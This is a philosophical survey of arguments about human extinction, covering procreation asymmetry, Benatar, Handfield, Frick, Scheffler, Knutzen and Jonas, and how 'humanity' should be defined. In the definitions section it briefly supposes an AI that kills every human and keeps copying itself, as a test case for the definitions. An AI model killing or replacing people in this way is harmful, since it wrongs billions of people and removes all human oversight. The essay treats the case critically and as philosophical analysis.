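People who think creating happy people is neutral usually think creating miserable people is bad. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry, and it can seem to count against survival. If 1% of Sagan's 500 trillion people were miserable, there would be 5 trillion bad lives, and it might seem that the other 495 trillion could not make up for them. Mogensen denies that the asymmetry supports opposition to having children. One way to resist the conclusion is to accept that neutrality is greedy, meaning that good lives can cancel the badness of miserable ones without themselves making the world better. But this reply depends on greediness, which led Broome to abandon neutrality.

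David Benatar argues that there is an asymmetry between the pleasures and pains within each life. For people who exist, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. We would normally say that a life with 100 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain was well worth having. On Benatar's view, the pleasure gives it no advantage over never existing, while the pain is a disadvantage, so it would be better not to create this person. Since every actual life contains some pain, he concludes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people".

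Benatar supports this by pointing out that we pity people who suffer in distant places, but don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. He also imagines two men, Sick and Healthy. Sick often becomes ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never becomes ill and has no capacity for quick recovery. This capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. Similarly, Benatar thinks pleasure benefits people who exist but gives them no advantage over those who never exist.

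The analogy is weak because quick recovery is useful only to someone who gets ill. Pleasure doesn't seem to be just a remedy, since people can enjoy a song without having been miserable first. The example of the island shows at most that absent pleasure isn't a misfortune for anyone. If that keeps it from being bad, we can ask why absent pain should be good when it doesn't benefit anyone either. Benatar could answer that this best explains why people must not create miserable children but needn't create happy ones. But contractualists can explain the same difference by saying that miserable children would have a complaint and absent happy ones wouldn't, and this doesn't imply that a life with one pinprick is worse than no life. If Benatar were right, humanity should let itself die out, with only the few births he allows to soften the decline.

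Handfield gives a less sweeping argument for humanity's eventual end. He is more sympathetic than most philosophers to the view that additional lives are bad or neutral, but he sets both possibilities aside and makes assumptions that favour survival. He assumes that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it has high enough wellbeing, and better for it not to exist if everyone has low enough wellbeing. He argues that even under these assumptions, impartial reasons to prolong the species will probably become reasons to end it.

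He uses a simple model in which a generation's wellbeing has two parts:

*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

Here *pᵢ* is the value of the private goods that generation *i* produces and enjoys itself, such as pleasant experiences. The term *sᵢ(n)* is the value of the shared goods it gets when later generations carry on its projects, and depends on the total number of generations, *n*. Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 3 and would gain shared goods worth 4 if one more generation followed. Because of harsh conditions, the next generation would have private goods worth −8, and as the last generation it would gain no shared goods. By having children, the present generation raises its own wellbeing from 3 to 7 but creates people who live at −8. If the generations are the same size, total wellbeing falls from 3 to −1. The present generation therefore has a partial reason to continue the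 species, but the impartial reasons favour stopping.

A few bad centuries wouldn't cause this reversal, because later generations might flourish and make up for them. Handfield doesn't think climate change or nuclear war would justify giving up now, since humanity might outlast the damage. The argument applies only when every later generation would probably be wretched and nobody could make their lives better. He thinks such a time is almost certain to come if humanity lasts long enough. The Sun will engulf the Earth in about five billion years, and the planet will be too hot to live on well before that. Moving to other stars would only postpone the problem, since the universe won't support life forever.

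Five billion years is 500 times Sagan's 10 million, so this reversal may be very far away. Until then, Handfield's assumptions give people an impartial reason to keep humanity going as long as enough later lives would be good. After that, the goal would be to end the species with as little suffering as possible. Handfield adds that if creating wretched people harms them, the last generation may be morally required to stop having children, because people may not harm the innocent for their own benefit. He expects that generation to be reluctant to recognise this, since their own projects would end with them.

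## Humanity's own value and its projects as reasons for survival

Someone who thinks that creating happy people is morally neutral can still want humanity to survive. Many people regret the death of a language even if the last speakers' grandchildren live just as well in another one, so their regret isn't about lost wellbeing. Several philosophers think that humanity is worth preserving in a similar way, or that it has to continue for the sake of things people have already done or begun. Their arguments don't count future lives as a reason for survival, although most require those lives to be good enough.

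### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

Frick, who defends neutrality about creating people, gives such an argument in *On the survival of humanity*:

1. Humanity has final value, as great works of art, cultures and natural wonders do.
2. The fitting response to something with this kind of value includes a disposition to make sure it survives.
3. Therefore, people have a reason to make sure humanity survives.

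Frick bases the first premise on the human ability to use complex language, respond to moral reasons, make and appreciate music, and have a sense of their own history. The second premise separates his argument from the one about additional lives. People can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more of the same kind. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to last, but doesn't want Egypt to build another. Frick can therefore want humanity to last longer without wanting each generation to be larger. He adds that the reason would give way if later lives were not worth living.

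Finneron-Burns objects in *‘Humanity’* that people, unlike the Sphinx, die, so humanity is like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. She argues that if Frick wants us to cherish individual humans, we could cherish them all and still let humanity die out. If he wants us to cherish humanity, we have to create some new people after all, and it is unclear how many. But Frick can accept both that we need some new people and that the number is unclear. A forester needs seedlings to keep a forest going, but that gives her no reason to plant as many as the land will hold. It is also vague how many trees make a forest, and nobody concludes from this that forests aren't worth preserving.

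A more serious difficulty is that a valuable thing isn't always better for lasting longer. A pianist who loves a sonata doesn't wish it went on for another hour. If humanity is like a sonata, we could love it and still be content for it to end well. Frick could reply that the composer wrote an ending for the sonata, while a language or a species just stops. This is plausible, but languages also suggest that our reason to preserve humanity may be weak. Parents who speak a dying language have some reason to teach it to their children, but we don't usually think they do wrong if they choose a more useful one. The childless generation may likewise have some reason to continue humanity, but do no wrong if it doesn't.

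G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) gives some support to Frick's second premise. It defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when we could replace it with something that has more. Suppose a museum could dissolve a good painting and use the pigments to make a slightly better one. Someone who cared only about the amount of value in the world should agree to this, but Cohen thinks a person can instead value the painting as the particular valuable thing it is. The bias has limits, so someone who has it could still sacrifice the painting for something much more important.

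If Cohen is right, it matters that humanity already exists. In the earlier example of the distant planet whose natives would be as happy and musical as human settlers, a defender of humanity no longer has to show that the human future would be better than the natives' future, or that descent has value. It may be enough that humanity is valuable and already here. But the childless generation stops maintaining humanity rather than destroying it, and most people think we have a stronger reason not to demolish a cathedral than to pay for its new roof.

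Cohen also thinks that people value things because of a special relation to them, as a man might value his father's watch. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Finding Oneself in the Other* calls this *personal* value and distinguishes it from *particular* value, which a thing has because it is that particular thing. Particular value could give anyone a reason to preserve humanity, while personal value gives only a partial reason, which people who feel no such attachment may lack. We cannot easily tell which kind of value explains our feelings about humanity, because everyone we can ask is human and so has a special relation to it.

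Philosophers also disagree about how to explain Cohen's bias. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass 2021) argues that consequentialists can account for many of Cohen's examples if they count a thing's historical significance as a source of final value. The old painting might then be worth more than the improved one, so the museum would maximise value by keeping it. This explanation works less well for humanity, because the natives would acquire a history of their own, and extinction would not undo ours.

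Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting explanations of the bias towards preserving existing valuable things, and argues that the third solves problems with the other two. On an attitudinal explanation, the reason to preserve humanity might lapse if people stopped valuing it, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted survival to be a goal for everyone. An object-affecting explanation looks more promising, because extinction would happen to humanity, whereas a civilisation that never arises can't lose anything.

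### What it is in humanity that has value

Frick's list of human capacities answers William James's question about what is so excellent about the survivors. But if humanity is valuable because people reason and make music, perhaps we should want reasoning and music to continue, and care about humanity only as a means to them.

*‘Humanity’* describes a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* lives on, but without complex language, art or science. Finneron-Burns suspects that many people who want humanity to survive would not be satisfied by this future. If she is right, they don't value the species apart from what its members can do.

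Cohen's idea offers a reply. A cathedral may be beautiful because of its proportions, but people who love it would not be content if someone replaced it with another of the same proportions. The proportions explain why the cathedral has value, but people value the cathedral itself. If an earthquake reduced it to rubble, there would be little reason to guard the rubble. Humanity could likewise have final value because of its capacities, and lose that value if it lost them.

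On this view, survival is more than a means to art and science, but it is worth pursuing only under certain conditions. A government that kept the species alive by suppressing all inquiry and feeling would destroy what made humanity worth preserving. The reply also depends on Cohen's claim that particular things matter. Someone who rejects that claim will probably think that anything able to reason and make music well enough could replace humanity.

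### Whether our own lives depend on later people

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler asks how much of what we value now depends on there being people after us. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after we die. Mark Johnston, reviewing the book for Boston Review, describes its two main examples. In the doomsday scenario, you will live a normal span, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. In the infertility scenario, which Scheffler takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no one has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, and humanity will end when the people now alive die.

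Scheffler thinks that in either scenario people would lose confidence in the worth of many of their activities. Someone working on a cancer treatment still decades away would have an obvious reason to stop, but he expects people to lose confidence in activities that don't aim at any later benefit too. He points out that we are fairly calm about the fact that everyone now alive will die, and that world leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it. He concludes that, in one specific sense, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

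Johnston doubts this comparison. We know the people we love are mortal, and we care about them as mortals, but we don't think of the species as having a familiar lifespan. This could explain why its end would shock us more, even if strangers mattered to us less. Johnston also thinks a fair test would make both losses equally vivid. Suppose a bomb will kill everyone you love in an hour. You can save them, but then a device will wipe out humanity after they have died naturally. Even this test is unfair, because future people greatly outnumber your friends, so a little benevolence towards each future person could decide your choice. Johnston therefore imagines that everyone he cares about belongs to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity, and that humanity will last only a few more generations if the tribe dies now. He admits he doesn't know what he would choose.

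Even if people would despair, they might be wrong to. Scheffler asks us to imagine that an all-powerful being could cure our despair either by giving humanity a future or by giving us a drug that made us falsely believe it had one. We would not think these equally good, so we seem to care whether people will really live after us. This argument is convincing for the cancer researcher, whose enthusiasm on the drug would rest on a false belief that people would use her treatment. It is less convincing for a man who has stopped enjoying dinner with his friends. If the dinners are still worth having, his friends could try to persuade him of that without deceiving him about the future.

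Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who comment on the lectures in the same book, argue that Scheffler has found a self-interested reason to want humanity to continue, namely that our own lives would go worse without successors. Scheffler replies that it matters little whether we call this egoism, since we would still be surprisingly vulnerable to what happens after our deaths. He may be right about the psychology, but needing something doesn't by itself make it a moral goal, as our need for air shows. Johnston makes a similar point about the Big Bang, on which everything we value depends.

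The needs of living people can still support moral claims. If a government were about to sterilise everyone, its citizens could complain that it was taking away their chance to have children and ruining the rest of their lives. But the childless generation has no such complaint, unless its members are mistaken in thinking that their lives are going well. In later work, Scheffler adds that the value of humanity itself gives us reasons to extend the chain of generations, and that these reasons don't depend on our attachments. They could apply to the childless generation, but they raise the same questions as Frick's reasons do.

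Johnston also suspects that Scheffler's argument requires more than survival, and that we need successors whose own lives are worthwhile. A future in which Mafia-like families fought one another across the galaxy, or in which people did nothing but appear on reality television, might not restore anyone's confidence.

This raises a problem, because some generation must be the last. If that generation's lives lose their worth because nobody follows, then the generation before it has no successors with worthwhile lives, and its lives lose their worth too. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation, including ours. Johnston's review mentions the possibility that the human future is a kind of Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones and collapses when there are no more. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy stops doing his homework because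 the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene would be less funny if the universe had only six months left.

We can avoid the problem if the dependence is limited. The last generation can still comfort the sick and enjoy music, so the generation before it does something worthwhile by training its doctors and musicians. Most projects also need successors for only a limited time. If people's projects last at most two hundred years, humanity's end ten thousand years from now doesn't harm ours.

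But for the same reason, Scheffler's argument gives us little cause to care whether humanity lasts ten thousand or twenty thousand years. James Lenman thinks the timing of extinction makes little difference from an impersonal standpoint. In "On Becoming Extinct" (2002), he argues that concerns of this kind make sense only from the standpoint of a particular generation. Each generation can reasonably hope not to be among the last few.

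### Unfinished projects

Lenman also denies that human history has a natural narrative shape that an early end would spoil. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett felt it would be a shame if so exciting a story stopped soon, but he regarded this as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) argues that everyone, not only people who share Bennett's preference, has some reason to want humanity to continue. Humanity has begun worthwhile projects that take many generations, and it would be good to complete them or bring them nearer to completion, which extinction soon would prevent.

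Knutzen's main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. We may never reach that goal, but we can tell when we have come closer to it. Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said after seeing the Lascaux cave paintings that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. On Knutzen's view, art can have *perpetuation-value*, which makes it good to keep making art, while science can also have *progress-value*, which makes it good to advance it. He thinks Scheffler concentrates on preserving what people already care about, and so says too little about why it matters to make progress.

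Knutzen argues that progress matters apart from its effect on wellbeing. He thinks that if physicists in the far future found a single theory of all physical forces, this would make humanity's future more meaningful even if it made nobody better off. We would also have some reason to choose a shorter future in which humanity reached its full potential over a long one with little cultural achievement, even if the long one contained more total wellbeing. People who value progress in this way therefore don't always have a reason to prefer a longer future.

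Knutzen considers the objection that such scientific progress might be pointless. The objection compares it to people passing a light from hand to hand so that together they form a beautiful pattern visible only from space. Nobody will ever see the pattern, and the people involved get nothing out of it, so there seems to be no reason to bother. Knutzen replies that science is different because it pursues something of genuine value, gives meaning to the lives of those who take part, and can be understood and cared about. This is a good reply as long as someone grasps the physics, although a critic could say that the value then lies in that person's understanding.

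It is less clear why it matters that the project is unfinished. Knutzen compares humanity to a climber, and says that being partway up a mountain isn't a reason to go on unless reaching the top would be worthwhile. But if it would be, the climber may have a similar reason to start. Likewise, if understanding nature is good, we could have had a reason to begin science as well as to finish it. Yet Knutzen says that the reasons he describes apply only once humanity has taken on such projects.

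Knutzen could appeal to the interests of people who have already contributed to science. He compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes, in which even the early runners share in the victory but lose their share if nobody finishes. But he thinks it would be narcissistic to care mainly about one's own contribution, and he doubts that what we owe to past people explains why extinction would be bad. Without such an appeal, his argument seems to depend mostly on the value of knowledge.

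A reviewer of Knutzen's paper asked whose business is unfinished, since for much of history only privileged people in a few cultures have taken part in science. Knutzen answers that a project need not be shared by everyone for its loss to be bad, and that science has very wide appeal. This may show that the loss would be bad, but it doesn't show that everyone must help prevent it. Villagers whose great-grandparents began a cathedral could agree that it would be magnificent and still decide to mend their own roofs instead. Most of us would think they were free to do so, unless they had promised to finish it. The childless generation never agreed to continue its ancestors' projects, and it would have to have children to pass them on.

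### Debts to the past

If people owe something to those who came before them, they may have a duty to continue humanity's project even though they never chose it. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong earlier people who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity. They hold that people who benefit from a sacrifice should not waste it, and that these sacrifices will be fully worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living.

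This argument applies directly to the childless generation. Its members may have consented to everything, but a soldier who died for the freedom of distant descendants did not. We think people can wrong the dead, for example by breaking a deathbed promise. Someone who inherits a house that her parents went hungry to pay for also seems to have some reason not to let it fall down.

Finneron-Burns makes two criticisms in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). The first is that "realising the benefits of a sacrifice" is ambiguous. In the soldier's case, if his grandchildren lived in freedom, perhaps they have already realised the benefit, and their own childless grandchildren take nothing away from it. But if he died so that as many people as possible would live in freedom, the benefit is never fully realised. The second criticism is that the argument assumes, without support, that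 people benefit from being brought into existence. If they don't, the childless generation doesn't deprive anyone of what the soldier tried to give.

Kaczmarek and Beard can answer the first criticism by saying that those who benefit from a sacrifice are entrusted with it and should get as much value from it as they can. But this seems too demanding. If parents give up their holidays to pay for their daughter's piano lessons, she may owe them gratitude and some effort, but she doesn't owe them a career as a pianist, even if that would make the most of their sacrifice. A debt that obliged each generation to have children, and then passed to those children, would be even harder to defend.

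Past people also made sacrifices for different ends. Some died for empires we are glad to have lost, and we don't owe it to the dead to restore those empires. Others fought so that their descendants could choose how to live, and the childless generation could fairly say that it was using that freedom. A debt to the dead may explain why it would be wrong to throw away humanity's future for trivial reasons, but such a debt seems unlikely to always outweigh the considered wishes of the living.

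### Whether morality requires its own continuation

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that humanity had a duty to continue whatever its members wanted. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he allowed that people could debate whether an individual may commit suicide, but denied that humanity may. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is moral responsibility in the world only if there are beings capable of it.
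2. Human beings are the only such beings we know of.
3. Our first responsibility is to make sure that responsibility itself remains possible.
4. Therefore, we must make sure that humanity continues to exist.

Jonas did not think we owe humanity's survival to future individuals, so the view that creating people is morally neutral is no objection to his position. Toby Ord, whom *‘Humanity’* quotes, similarly says that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and that if we fail, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world.

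The first two premises are fairly safe, so the argument depends on the third. Most duties don't require anyone to make sure that they continue to apply. I must keep my promises, but I don't have to make any. If nobody is left, nobody breaks a moral rule. Knutzen takes the same view of justice. He thinks the duty to create fair institutions is a reason to make sure that any future society has them, but not a reason to have a future society.

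A defender of Jonas could say that morality not only governs existing people but also produces good things, such as courage and kindness, without which the world would be poorer. But this is a claim about the value of moral beings and resembles Frick's argument, with responsibility in place of music and his other examples. And as far as we know, only those who can act rightly can act wrongly, so extinction would end cruelty and betrayal as well as kindness. Jonas needs to show that the good is worth having despite the bad, which doesn't follow from the fact that morality needs moral agents.

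Others could also need moral beings, as a town that has fires needs a fire brigade, though this need would not justify creating harm for moral beings to relieve. If humanity disappeared, wild animals would still suffer from hunger and disease, and no one would be left who might learn how to help them. This is a better reason for survival, but it values survival only as a means, and it depends on whether people would help animals more than they harmed them.

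Contractualists have a different reason to reject Jonas's conclusion. Finneron-Burns argues that the loss of rational life doesn't by itself give anyone a personal complaint. Jonas himself held that the duty to preserve humanity rests on a claim about existence that belongs to metaphysics rather than ethics. If so, a duty to preserve morality doesn't follow from morality alone. Someone first has to show that it is better that moral beings exist than that none do.

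### Weighing humanity against the lives of its members

Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard all accept that the quality of future lives matters too. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that they can't explain how to weigh this quality against the additional value they find in humanity's survival. He defends the rival view that the value of humanity's future is just the total wellbeing of the people in it.

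He expects defenders of an additional value to agree that extinction would be better than a future in which every life was just barely not worth living, but worse than one in which every life was just barely worth living. We can imagine a series of futures between these two, each with one more life worth living and one fewer not worth living than the one before. Somewhere in the series, survival becomes better than extinction.

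Suppose there would be 1,000 future people, each with a wellbeing of 1 or −1, and that extinction has a value of 0. The table shows the value of survival if we add 0, 1 or 200 for humanity itself.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Wellbeing alone | With 1 added | With 200 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,200 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | −1 | 198 |
| 400 | 600 | −200 | −199 | 0 |
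| 399 | 601 | −202 | −201 | −2 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −999 | −800 |

If the added value is 1, it makes a difference only when good and bad lives exactly balance. Fanciullo thinks this is much less than people mean by humanity's final value. If the added value is 200, survival is better than extinction even with 599 bad lives and 401 good ones. But a defender would need to explain why the figure is 200 and not 50 or 700, and Fanciullo sees no principled answer.

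Defenders could say instead that humanity has its additional value only when total wellbeing isn't negative. Fanciullo replies that this view would hardly differ from his own, because the two would disagree only when total wellbeing was exactly zero. That is true of whether survival is better than extinction, but not of how much better it is. With 501 good lives and 499 bad ones, survival would be worth 2 on his view and 202 on theirs. This difference could determine how much the present generation should give up to prevent extinction, or whether people should prefer a human future to an equally happy one without humans. A different weakness of the conditional view is that making one slightly good life slightly bad could remove a very large value.

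Another possibility is that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. In an example Fanciullo borrows from Parfit, neither Einstein nor Bach is the greater genius, yet one more good paper by Einstein would not put him ahead. Humanity's value and the wellbeing of its members could be similarly hard to compare. Fanciullo admits that this is coherent but says the problem remains, because survival must at some point become definitely worse than extinction as the number of bad lives rises, and he thinks any choice of that point would be arbitrary.

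He does not claim to have proved that humanity lacks additional value. The exact point might exist even if we cannot find it. He still thinks we should be suspicious of such a value, especially when a simpler view gives clear answers.

Fanciullo's challenge requires more precision than we expect elsewhere. Nobody can say exactly how many people's comfort a city should sacrifice to save its cathedral, but we don't conclude that the cathedral has no value beyond the pleasure it gives. Fanciullo can give clear answers partly because he assumes that every additional good life makes the world better, which people who accept neutrality deny. But his challenge is harder to avoid for anyone who says that humanity's value should override other goals, because they need at least a rough idea of how great that value is. Neither the comparison with art nor the appeal to past sacrifices provides one.

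## What would count as humanity surviving

Anyone who weighs humanity's survival against other goals has to decide what must survive. Suppose Ruth and Clara both give money to a fund for preventing human extinction. Ruth hopes there will still be human families in ten thousand years. Clara would be content for machines to replace us if they were intelligent and happy. Both women want to prevent asteroid strikes and engineered plagues, since either could kill everyone before any such machines existed. But if a laboratory asks the fund to help it design our replacements, Clara may want to pay for the work and Ruth may want to stop it.

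### Three definitions

Ruth probably uses "humanity" in its plain sense, for the species *Homo sapiens*, which will be extinct when its last member dies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the study of risks to humanity's whole future, instead defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He sees no reason to think the boundaries of a biological species match anything we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, he thinks this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

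In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use "human" to mean both *Homo sapiens* and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have". A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do. The descendants may belong to another species and need not be biological. Greaves and MacAskill take the possibility of conscious AI seriously because, according to the leading philosophical theories of mind, consciousness doesn't depend on biology.

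Suppose an AI kills every human next year, then keeps running factories and copying itself. Humanity is extinct under the species definition but has survived under Bostrom's, because the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth. Under the definition that Greaves and MacAskill use, the answer depends on the AI's moral status. The word "descendants" in that definition probably doesn't exclude the AI, since a son who murders his parents is still their son.

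| Definition of humanity | If the AI has no moral status | If the AI has at least our moral status |
|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Survives |
| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of at least comparable moral status | Extinct | Survives |

Bostrom is also willing to count human minds copied onto computers, so he can't deny that an AI is intelligent *life* on the grounds that a machine has no living body. He wouldn't have to welcome the AI, though. He says that even a future in which a small human population "ekes out a miserable existence" would be an existential catastrophe, his term for an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He could say the same of a future that belonged to an AI with worthless aims, but he would then be objecting to what had survived.

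Bostrom's definition also includes beings with no connection to us. If we died out and the descendants of raccoons became intelligent ten million years later, they would count as Earth-originating intelligent life. Greaves and MacAskill would exclude them because they would not be our descendants.

People who write about existential risk don't always distinguish these definitions. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts Bostrom's definition with the one used by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, a threat to "our entire species". But Bostrom also wrote in 2002 of risks to "humankind as a whole". Mogensen points out that the choice of definition is less likely to matter if we ask only about the near future, when there will probably be fewer hard cases. But an AI that killed everyone would be a hard case even if it were built soon.

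### Possible links between us and our successors

We might hope to choose between the definitions by asking what connects us to our possible successors, which could be of at least five kinds. Natural evolution might slowly turn *Homo sapiens* into another species. People might also redesign their own genes. Salon (2023) describes a scenario in which this produces a new "posthuman" species in one or two generations, perhaps with technology built into its members' bodies. Computers might run copies of human minds that kept the originals' memories, skills, values and consciousness. An AI might learn from human books, music and conversation. Another AI might learn entirely from artificial worlds unrelated to human life, so that its only connection to us was that we built it.

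| Successor | Genetic descent | Gradual change | Memory and culture | Shared values | Made by us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally evolved species | Yes | Yes | Perhaps very little | Unknown | Born, not designed |
| Genetically redesigned species | Partly | No | Yes, if we raise them | Depends on the design | Yes |
| Copied human minds | No | No | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes |
| AI trained on human culture | No | No | At least the records | Possibly | Yes |
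| AI with only its origin in common | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Each case in the series is biologically further from us than the one before, but not always further in other respects. A naturally evolved species a million years from now might never have heard of Shakespeare, while a copied mind could remember seeing *Hamlet*.

Palaeontologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears only by evolving into a new one. Finneron-Burns suggests in *‘Humanity’* that few scholars of existential risk would regret this happening to humans, and that the new species would probably have greater abilities than ours. But evolution can also remove abilities. Some cave fish have lost the eyes their ancestors had, and our descendants could lose much of their intelligence if large brains stopped being worth the food they need. Genetic descent can also connect beings that have little else in common.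 We descend from fish that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, but nobody thinks those fish have survived as us. Most people outside Africa get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and we still call Neanderthals extinct.

Genetic descent doesn't seem necessary either. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but billions upon billions of minds running on computers, originally created by scanning humans. Their psychology and virtual bodies are much like ours. They have no genes, but many of us would think this outcome very different in value from extinction as we usually imagine it.

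Gradualness alone doesn't seem to explain why evolution is less alarming than replacement. Gradual change gives parents time to know and teach their children, and it gives people a chance to notice a mistake and turn back. But it can end anywhere, even with a species that isn't conscious. A sudden change might take away very little that we value. If gene therapy made the next generation immune to cancer but unable to interbreed with ours, its members would be a new species by one common biological test, though they could still go to the same schools and laugh at the same jokes.

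At the end of *On the survival of humanity*, Frick describes a case in which only memory and culture are missing. Humans continue to exist as a series of separate generations, each of which starts from scratch and never learns that another came before it. Frick says that the species survives but that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Finneron-Burns takes this loss to include people's knowledge of those who lived before them and their connections with those who will live after.

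Another explanation is that each generation would achieve less. People who had to reinvent arithmetic would never develop modern medicine, and their lives would probably be shorter and harder. To separate the two explanations, suppose that a machine gives every generation a library of science and music it has invented. These people would know as much as we do and have music as good as Bach's, but nobody would remember Bach or anyone else from an earlier generation. Many of us would still feel that something had been lost, so the connection to earlier generations probably matters to us in itself. It is less clear that it would matter to them, since they would not know what they were missing.

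An AI trained on human culture would have the records that Frick's generations lack, and might know more of our books and songs than any person ever has. But a culture needs more than records to continue. A scholar can know a great deal about Aztec religion without practising it. The children of immigrants often carry on a culture that none of their ancestors knew, because they grow up in it and come to care about it. Whether the AI would carry on our culture therefore depends partly on whether it could care about anything, and on what it cared about.

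Shared values therefore seem a better test, though human beings have never all shared the same values. The Aztecs sacrificed captives to their gods, which almost everyone now thinks monstrous. If humanity survived only as long as its values did, it would have ended many times already. Mogensen describes a more careful view, on which our successors' values may become very different from ours as long as they change for the right reasons, so that we could ratify the steps that led from our values to theirs. We might ratify a change that came from argument and experience, as the rejection of slavery partly did, but not one caused by a drug that made people indifferent to cruelty.

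Each generation's approval of the next would not be enough. Parents might accept children slightly harsher than themselves, and this might repeat until nobody objected to torture. So a defender of this view has to say which reasons for changing one's values are good ones. That is an ethical question, and we can't answer it by finding out who counts as human. Successors could also share our values by coincidence, as the natives of a distant planet might, without continuing anything of ours.

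The only link between us and the last AI in the series is that we made it. But people also made plastic bags, and nobody thinks that humanity would survive in them. If someone answers that plastic bags aren't intelligent, then they care about intelligence, which an alien could also have. A man who starts a forest fire is responsible for the damage, but he doesn't live on in the fire. In the same way, we may be responsible for what we make without surviving in it.

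### The parallel with a person's survival

We could require several of these links at once, or say that humanity survives to a degree that depends on how many hold. Parfit took a similar approach to the survival of individual people in *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that what matters in a person's survival can be preserved without identity, that is, even if no later person is the same person.

In one of Parfit's examples, surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and both resulting people wake up with your memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, you would have survived. Since both worked, there are two people. You can't be identical to both, and there is no good reason to say that you are one rather than the other. So neither is you, but you haven't lost anything that you would have kept if one transplant had failed. Parfit concluded that identity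 is not what matters in survival.

Parfit thought that what matters in survival is a relation with two parts. The first, psychological connectedness, consists of direct links, as when someone remembers an experience or carries out an earlier intention. The second, psychological continuity, consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being six, but she is continuous with that child through the years between. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thought it more important than continuity. He also thought the cause of these links didn't matter, so a reliable machine could preserve them as well as a brain could.

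Much of this applies to a species. Suppose half of humanity settles on a distant planet and the two halves slowly evolve into different species. Each would have an equal claim to be the continuation of *Homo sapiens*, so perhaps neither would be the same species. But it would be strange to mourn this as we would mourn the death of everyone. Natural evolution might likewise give us continuity without much connectedness. Each generation would be close to the next, but distant ones would have little in common with us. We might care less and less about later generations without thinking that humanity had ended on any particular date.

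Parfit also thought that some questions about identity are empty, meaning that we could know all the facts and have only a choice of words left to make. In his example, a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. We would learn nothing more about what happened by deciding whether it is the same club. Whether a genetically redesigned species is still humanity may also be an empty question.

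This conclusion is easier to accept for a species than for a person. A woman who knows that someone will wake up in pain tomorrow wants to know whether she will be that person, and she finds it hard to believe that this is only a question about words. Humanity has no experiences apart from those of its members, so it can't have a similar worry.

The parallel is weaker when we ask which relation matters. Many people who want to survive would accept something like Parfit's answer, since they want to keep their memories, plans and character. People who want humanity to survive agree less about what matters. Ruth may care mainly about families and Clara about intelligence and happiness, so they will give different weight to the links in the series. Parfit's argument can persuade both of them to stop asking whether our successors would literally be humanity, but they would still have to decide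 what to ask instead.

The parallel also fails because humanity consists of people, who can be wronged, unlike the cells a body constantly replaces. An AI that killed everyone would wrong billions of people, even if it preserved every book and melody. Copying the minds of half the population would do nothing for the other half. So although humanity survives a complete change of members every century or so, it would not be acceptable to bring one about by killing the current members.

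### Putting value into the definition

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, to reflect what she thinks many people value about it. On this definition, humanity can end while *Homo sapiens* still exists. This happens if a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. It also happens if every human being lives a wretched life, possibly under a totalitarian world government, or if her hypothetical virus takes away people's ability to reason. Humanity also ends, on her definition, if uploaded minds or AI systems replace us, even if they can do everything we can and are flourishing.

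This definition has an odd implication for the wretched population. Suppose that the world government falls after two hundred years and people begin to flourish again. Humanity would then have gone extinct and come back, although people were alive the whole time. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived but people's lives were terrible. Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity "survives in a flourishing state" rather than that it "grimly soldiers on". Finneron-Burns asks whether he thinks flourishing is part of what humanity is or part of what gives humanity its value. If it is only part of humanity's value, we can say that the wretched people are human and still think that nobody should have brought about such a future.

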